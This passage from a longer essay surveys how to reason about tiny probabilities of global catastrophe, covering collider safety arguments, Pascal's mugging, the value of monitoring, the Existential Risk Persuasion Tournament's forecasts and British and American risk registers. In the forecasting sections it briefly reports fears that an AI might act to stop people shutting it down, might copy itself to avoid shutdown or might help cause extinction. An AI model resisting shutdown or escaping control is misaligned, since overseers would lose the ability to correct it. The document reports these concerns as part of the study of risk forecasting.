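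The flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

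Allowing for error raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. With a middling estimate, a flaw in the report could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the chance of catastrophe in the example is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

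### The collider case

Particle colliders provided a real test of this reasoning. The main fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in the United States, was that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, on the Moon and elsewhere, without destroying anything we can see.

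Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in one influential version of the argument, which put the risk below 1 in 500 million per year of operation. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument that experts had relied on when they approved it. Even if disasters that destroy planets were common in the universe, observers would be found only on the planets that had escaped, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

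Ord and colleagues examined the Large Hadron Collider, where the main worry was that it might create black holes. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to think it was that low.

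These numbers are illustrative, and the paper did not claim that the collider was dangerous. It called for further analysis before anyone treated the existing safety report as final. It also praised that report for using several arguments in sequence. The safety report argued first that any black holes from the collider should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous charged ones. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

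If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. These three share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone. Ord and colleagues also recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show the danger is real.

Five years earlier, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) had criticised how the RHIC physicists judged whether a risk was small enough. Their two figures for a strangelet disaster over the collider's ten-year life, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million, were upper limits on the risk, not estimates. The true risk might be zero, as it would be if current theory is right. But anyone who relies on a limit alone has to ask whether they would accept a risk that high. With 6 billion people alive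 at the time, the limits corresponded to up to 60,000 and 120 expected deaths respectively. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

One of the teams originally said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. The team based its limits on the Moon's survival, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if cosmic rays created dangerous strangelets at the highest rate those limits allow, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of lasting until now.

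Kent then asked what risk would be consistent with other safety rules. British radiation policy did not accept a risk of killing about five people if it was above one in a million a year. Scaled to the world's population, that limit becomes about 1 in 10^15 a year. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

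Kent's standard is probably too strict to use. If every safety argument has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the standard can be met only if the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100 billion even when the argument is flawed, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence. Kent concedes that the possible benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but says that its defenders should then argue openly that the benefits are worth the risk. His own paper also supports Ord and colleagues' point about errors, since in 2015 he corrected a limit he had misreported by a factor of two.

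### When huge stakes make any claim look important

Even if the chance of error keeps every probability well above zero, not every strange fear deserves money. Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any mechanism by which it could, they argue, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works less well when a claim comes with a proposed reason why one choice is more dangerous than the other.

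In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and has to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep the promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal gives him the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

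The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint of beer and appeals, instead of to magic, to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action could affect it. This makes the problem similar to longtermist arguments for tiny reductions in extinction risk.

Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that for any guaranteed good, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the guarantee. In one of Wilkinson's cases, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion people. *On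 two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states the view for disasters as well: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking because it multiplies the prize by ten for a very small extra risk. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living beyond that night.

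Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three awkward implications. Under a reckless theory, the whole series of swaps is worth making. Under a timid theory, at some point an enormous increase in the prize does not justify a slight increase in risk. Under any other theory, option A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

### The main replies, and what each one costs

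In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and risk analysts still use a version of this idea called the *de minimis* principle. Officials who ignored anything less likely than one in a million would not pay the mugger.

A rule that ignores every hazard below some threshold of probability can miss a large combined risk, because small risks add up. Suppose 10,000 separate hazards each fall below the threshold, with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that at least one strikes is still about 1 in 200. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such a rule will either ignore risks that matter, including in some cases the certain death of a person, or be impossible for people with limited information to apply. The result also depends on how an analyst describes a hazard,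 since a pandemic may be above the threshold while every strain that might cause one could be below it.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a repaired version that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties, but it is still timid. In another timid theory, value has a ceiling, so beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. The good an action does would then depend on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might count for very little because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

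Despite these problems, an agency with a small staff needs some way to decide which hazards to leave unexamined. Terje Aven and a co-author defend the *de minimis* principle as useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) sets out to answer their defence. Calling the principle useful seems reasonable if officials treat the threshold as a rule for saving time and occasionally check how much total risk they are ignoring.

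Another reply is that the probability of a claim should shrink as its stakes grow. Bostrom's Pascal reasons like this at first, giving the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009) observes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, a larger promise never increases the expected gain. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind for claims that one person can affect a vast number of others.

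However, someone with such a prior may refuse to believe good evidence. Suppose the penalty gives a claim a starting chance of 1 in 10^16. Evidence that multiplies the odds by a billion would convince almost anyone in ordinary life, but here it raises the chance only to 1 in 10 million. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's penalty for this reason. A shrinking prior is most convincing when the only evidence for a claim is somebody's word, because a person can easily add zeros to a promise. It is less suitable for hazards that leave physical traces. Astronomers can count large asteroids as well as small ones, even though the large ones would kill far more people.

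Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This resembles Ord and colleagues' argument, but it applies to estimates of a large benefit as well as to estimates of a low probability. An official who distrusts a calculation showing that a hazard is negligible should also distrust a calculation showing that a programme against it would be worth trillions.

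Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion and argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to refute it. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Another objection is that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so long shots will eventually succeed if enough people follow the same policy.

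This reply has some force for chances of one in a million, but with chances of 1 in 10^100, there will never be enough choices on Earth for it to apply. Accepting fanaticism also means letting a billion people die for such a gamble. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a reckless theory must value any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite certainty. A government that followed such a theory would give its money to whoever described the largest stakes.

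All the replies to Pascal's mugging have serious problems, but most decisions about monitoring do not require choosing among them. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is 100 billion times as high as the chance that Pascal gave the mugger, and people regularly insure against, regulate and design for risks that small. The dispute about fanaticism matters when advocates would defend spending on a hazard just as firmly if its probability were a million times lower.

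### What a warning is worth

Monitoring a hazard helps only if people make better decisions because of what they learn, since monitoring usually does not change the hazard itself. The value of information is the expected gain from those better decisions, and it can be zero even when the information is true and interesting.

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, it will cause $100 million of damage unless people spend $20 million on protection that prevents all of it. Without more information, their best choice is to do nothing, at an expected cost of $10 million. A perfect test would let them buy protection only if the hazard was real. That would cost $2 million on average, so the test is worth up to $8 million.

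| What people have | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $10 million | – |
| Perfect test | $2 million | $8 million |
| Test that finds 80% of real hazards, with 10% false alarms | $5.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Test that finds 80% of real hazards, with 50% false alarms | $10 million | $0 |
| Perfect test, but no protective measure exists | $10 million | $0 |

The test in the fourth row gives a false alarm in half of all harmless cases, so after an alarm the chance that the hazard is real is only about 15%. The expected damage is then $15 million, which is less than the $20 million price of protection, so people would do best to ignore the alarm. The test therefore has no value, even though it detects as many real hazards as the test above it. This is why structured monitoring needs stated criteria for an alert and a check on false alarms.

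The same reasoning applies to a global hazard. Suppose that an unnamed hazard would cause a loss of $100 trillion, that a monitoring programme costs $10 million a year, and that a usable warning would avert 1% of the loss, or $1 trillion. The programme breaks even when

yearly chance of a usable warning × $1 trillion = $10 million

The yearly chance of an event that the programme detects and that people can act on must therefore exceed 1 in 100,000. This threshold is harder to meet than it may sound, because that chance is the product of several others. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the programme would detect it in time in half of cases, and people could act on a fifth of those warnings, then the programme just breaks even. Warnings that would have come anyway, for instance from ordinary scientific work, do not count.

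A monitoring programme should also do more good than other uses of the same money. Another project would break even on the same $10 million if it lowered the chance of the same $100 trillion loss by 1 in 10 million, for example from 0.1% to 0.09999%. If it lowered the chance by 1 in a million, it would be worth ten times its cost and should be funded ahead of a monitoring programme worth twice its cost.

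Some hazards can't give a usable warning. One fear about particle colliders was that they might trigger a change in the vacuum of space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No signal travels faster than light, so no instrument could warn anyone. Research into whether a collider was safe could still have been valuable, because people could decide not to switch it on.

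More often, a warning is useless because nobody has prepared for it. In the example, if people could act on only 2% of timely warnings instead of 20%, the expected benefit would fall to $1 million a year, a tenth of the cost. If a response plan costing another $1 million a year raised the share to 40%, the benefit would be $20 million for a total cost of $11 million. A better telescope or sensor could at most double the original benefit, since the programme already detects half of the events in time. Asteroid surveys can have an advantage because, with enough notice, a deflection mission might prevent the whole loss instead of 1% of it. If every warning averted the whole loss, the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 10 million a year.

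The possibility of model error can help a programme break even, but only up to a limit. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an event at one in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. If people could detect and act on a tenth of events, the programme would break even only if the yearly chance was about 10% when the argument was flawed. That would be hard to believe for a natural hazard, because such a likely event would almost certainly have happened within the past century. A new technology has no such record to count against the 10% figure. In either case, a flaw in the theory would also make detection less likely, because the programme's designers used the theory to decide what to look for.

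### Strength of evidence and size of estimate

A precise probability may have no evidence behind it. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found convincing reasons why it would not, but did not calculate a probability. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and thought it far too large.

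Two hazards with the same estimated probability may therefore deserve different treatment. Suppose a published estimate gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and a funder would have guessed 1 in 10 million for both before seeing it. A simple way to combine the guess with the estimate is to average their exponents, with more weight on the estimate when the evidence for it is better. If the estimate gets 90% of the weight for the better-supported hazard and 10% for the other, the results are about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 4 million. Only the better-supported hazard is then likely enough for the monitoring programme to break even.

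This correction matters most when people choose from a long list. If 100 hazards each have a true chance of 1 in a million, and the estimates may be up to 100 times too high or too low, the hazards at the top of the list will appear to have a chance of nearly 1 in 10,000, only because their estimates are too high by the most. The problem gets worse as the list of speculative hazards grows.

However, averaging exponents gives a central guess, while expected loss depends on the mean. A small chance that the true probability is very high can raise the mean considerably, so weak evidence does not show that a hazard is small. Strong evidence does not always point to a large hazard either. Asteroids have about the best evidence of any extinction risk, because an impact has already wiped out many species, but that evidence also shows that large impacts are rare. A funder should therefore not simply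 move money towards the best-documented hazards.

The strength of the evidence behind an estimate can help decide what kind of work to pay for. When a large estimate has strong support, paying for protection makes sense. When the support is weak, a small study may be best because its results could still change the decision. If a $1 million study has a 1 in 20 chance of showing that a hazard deserves a programme with a net benefit of $100 million, the study's expected benefit is $5 million. A study has no such benefit if no plausible result would change the decision.

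*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes three conditions that a claim about tiny probabilities and huge stakes should meet before anyone gives it much weight. People should be confident of a lower bound on its probability and an upper bound on its impact. They should also have searched for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as large or larger. The bounds stop an advocate from rescuing a claim by raising the stakes whenever the probability falls. Without the search, a hazard can get money just because somebody proposed it. A funder who is asked to watch for extraterrestrial contact, for example, should first look for other speculative hazards with an equally good case.

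## Expert estimates, forecasts and government risk registers

For most global catastrophes, nobody can calculate a probability, so funders and governments rely on judgement. This may be one author's estimate, the median estimate of a group, or an assessment by officials and their specialist advisers.

Many writers quote Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. These are one well-read philosopher's judgements, and they depend heavily on which outcome he was estimating. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, which implies that about 1 in 50 such wars would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A reader who is more pessimistic about nuclear winter could accept the 5% and still think the 1 in 1,000 is several times too low.

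### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get comparable estimates from a group was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The experts typically worked in university departments, laboratories or think tanks.

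*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) bases its estimates of biological risk on the tournament and describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next the organisers merged the groups so that the two sides could argue with each other before forecasting again.

The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on questions about 2100, because nobody will know the answers for decades, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. The organisers hoped that people who predict their peers' answers accurately also forecast events accurately. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports some evidence that this holds for short-range questions, but says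 it is unclear whether it holds for long-range ones.

The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the two groups as a whole. Reciprocal scores may not track accuracy, so this is a weak reason to prefer the lower numbers. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

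### The numbers side by side

The table sets Ord's estimates beside the tournament's medians. "Specialists" are experts on the hazard in that row, except in the last row.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Super-forecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Super-forecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Specialists: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
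| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| All hazards | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The columns measure different outcomes. In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, and his estimates cover 20 more years. The main tournament had no separate question on extinction from human-caused climate change. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out that the tournament's question about natural hazards excluded pathogens. The institute asked about pathogens in separate surveys because its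 funders feared that an open discussion would generate dangerous ideas.

Superforecasters rank nuclear weapons above AI for catastrophe and AI above nuclear weapons for extinction. They think a nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity but would hardly ever kill everyone, and that an AI catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction. Ord agrees that AI is the greater threat to humanity's survival, but he puts the risk at 100 times that of nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at about five times. He rates engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters think nuclear weapons are seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

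Comparing rows in a specialist column is risky, because different people supplied each number. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear ones. Only seven biologists and biosecurity specialists completed the final survey on pathogens, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Their 1% estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But when Williams groups all the experts together, biological risks rank lowest of the three human-made hazards.

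Both groups of participants gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. After the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risk, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They apparently thought nuclear war was the bigger problem but AI was more neglected.

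Later surveys have looked more closely at nuclear weapons. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reported medians of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a pilot study that also compared skilled forecasters with specialists, on whether a first nuclear use would escalate.

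The 2024 result for superforecasters is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the chance of at least 10 million deaths over the same period can't be lower. The samples were different, and the 2022 forecast covered seven more years, but adjusting for the longer period lowers the 1.83% only to about 1.4%. Two careful surveys can therefore differ by more than the entire estimated risk of a small hazard.

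### Why they disagree most about AI

AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ten percentage points higher than superforecasters did, the widest gap for any hazard. In relative terms, the widest gap was for extinction from engineered pathogens, which specialists rated 100 times as likely as superforecasters did, though only seven specialists gave estimates.

Participants disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive and what it could do if it did. Some doubted that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power and data. Others thought extinction would be hard to bring about, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Those who were more worried listed many possible means, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI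 system might need to succeed only once. They also thought a system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down.

The disagreement about timing explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

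Nuclear forecasters had a longer record but disagreed about how to use it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the most common starting rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or started from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how often one would end in war. Some who started from zero used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. With 77 years, the limit is 3.9%. An event with that yearly chance would be about 95% likely to happen by 2100, so the rule excludes very little.

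From the history of disease, teams commonly estimated a yearly chance of 0.3 to 0.35% that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. For natural pathogens, superforecasters settled on 3.63% and biological experts on 8.14%. Most forecasters had lowered the historical rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and better health, but the record doesn't show how much to lower it, so the size of the reduction was a matter of judgement.

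AI has no comparable record, so a forecaster must decide how far to trust an argument with many steps. Ord and colleagues raised the same problem about safety reports, but here it applies to an argument that a hazard is large.

### What happened when they argued

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. They think people instead look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others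 were.

Participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. A better format might therefore have brought the two sides closer.

The institute tested that possibility with a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

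The worried group's median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the five-point fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk had begun getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

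Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

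Part of the exercise was to find "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. If a question has a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, that answer might lower their estimate to 6.2%, while the other answer would raise it to 29.7%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

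Even a good test in the near future would not resolve most of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what more intelligent species have done to other species, such as humans driving large mammals to extinction on most continents. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, to a group of very bad outcomes that included extinction and a halving of the population.

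The gap may matter less to a funder than it seems. Several sceptics thought that even their own figures were too high to tolerate. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. Treating the two alike would be a mistake in a strict ranking by expected loss, since the expected loss is 25 times as large in the second case, but it is reasonable if the measures are cheap enough to be worth funding at either probability.

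### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| Outcome | Chance that superforecasters gave it | Chance that AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
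| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' greater accuracy about AI does not show that they are also right about catastrophe, because they made larger errors than superforecasters about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for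 climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's estimate.

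The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so a funder cannot use these results to choose between the columns of the table. The AI results do cast doubt on how soon superforecasters expected capable systems. For instance, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. But the survey after the tournament suggests that a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would put the chance of extinction at about 1%, still well below the experts' original 3%.

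### How wording and recruitment affect the numbers

People find it hard to express very small chances. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, 478 college graduates gave a median 1% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2030, and the same for 2050. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 was 0.001%. Many of the graduates may have chosen 1% because it was the smallest number that came to mind.

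The institute also asked the public about extinction using odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A reader of the tournament report noticed that this lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Another reader suspected that the examples of very unlikely events given alongside the odds had more effect than the format. Either way, the wording changed the public's answers by far more than the difference between any two hazards in the table.

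An institute staff member replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it would still change a risk by a factor of 1,000. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, the order of the hazards is more trustworthy than the percentages, because a change of format would probably push all the answers in the same direction.

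A survey's median also depends on who takes part. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI risk. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is may have influenced every answer. If such a survey added a speculative hazard, the same people would probably rate it highly too.

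None of the sources in the table lists extraterrestrial contact separately. Scientists have given opinions on whether alien life exists, but that is a different question from whether contact would cause a catastrophe.

### How the British government ranks risks

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the British government, lists the most serious acute risks to the country in a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It publishes a version called the National Risk Register. *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a National Audit Office report, describes how the assessment method applies to one of these risks.

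Officials first choose a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event that planners can prepare for. For space weather, the Met Office (the national weather service) and a group of scientists use a solar storm about as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, the largest on record, which disrupted telegraphs. Officials then estimate how likely such an event is. In 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5 to 25%.

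Next they assess the harm. A storm of that size could disrupt air travel for weeks, cut off electricity in some places and interfere with satellite navigation. In 2022 the government estimated the cost to the economy at around £9 billion, though the auditors consider that figure uncertain. A risk's likelihood and impact determine its position on a grid, or matrix, with the most likely and most harmful events in one corner. The Cabinet Office also makes one or more departments responsible for preparing for each risk.

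A grid is easy to read but discards much information. A 5% chance of losing £9 billion over five years is an expected loss of £450 million, and a 25% chance is an expected loss of £2.25 billion, yet both fall in the same likelihood band. If the top impact level has no upper limit, an event that kills 10,000 people can get the same impact score as one that kills ten million.

Multiplying the scores can rank two risks in the opposite order from their expected deaths. Suppose officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A flood with a 20% chance of killing 50 people might get 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, making 12. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of killing ten million would get 1 and 5, making 5. The flood ranks higher, although it has 10 expected deaths and the catastrophe has 10,000.

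The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found a similar problem in practice. The committee, which had access to a restricted version of the national assessment, concluded that the process was biased against unlikely but very harmful risks. It added that scoring likelihood and impact might be misleading and give false confidence about priorities. The process also neglected long-term risks and the way one failure can cause others, such as a power cut that stops communications and then fuel deliveries.

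AI risk ranks especially low over a five-year period. In the tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. A register based on these forecasts would place AI far below nuclear war in the short term but near it in the long term. When they made the 2030 forecasts, the superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

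The Blackett Review of unlikely, high-impact risks, which the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office requested, had already advised officials on these weaknesses. It urged them to use more outside experts, consider unlikely risks more readily, and adopt warning systems that could detect early signs of such events. The Lords committee went further and argued that officials should spend less effort on forecasting separate disasters and more on general resilience, because the next emergency may not match any scenario.

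### The American assessment

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which led to the RAND assessment, covers only catastrophic and existential risks. RAND therefore compared six global hazards instead of a national list that runs from floods to terrorism. The six include AI but not severe space weather, which the British government counts among its most serious natural hazards.

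An assessment limited to extreme risks avoids one weakness of a national register, because common emergencies can't push rare catastrophes down the list. One drawback is that the law requires a report only once every ten years, and the tournament's AI forecasts were badly out of date after three. The relative ranking of volcanoes and asteroids will hardly change in a decade, but an assessment of AI could become obsolete long before the next report is due.

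According to Sundaram and Mani, the Act also requires officials to consider these risks in disaster planning. Britain has had a register for longer, so its experience is a better guide to whether listing a risk leads to preparation.

### Whether a place on a register leads to preparation

For a decade before Covid-19, the British government ranked a pandemic among its "tier-1" security risks, the highest category. Other countries admired its risk assessment system, but according to the House of Lords committee, the UK was clearly unprepared when the virus arrived.

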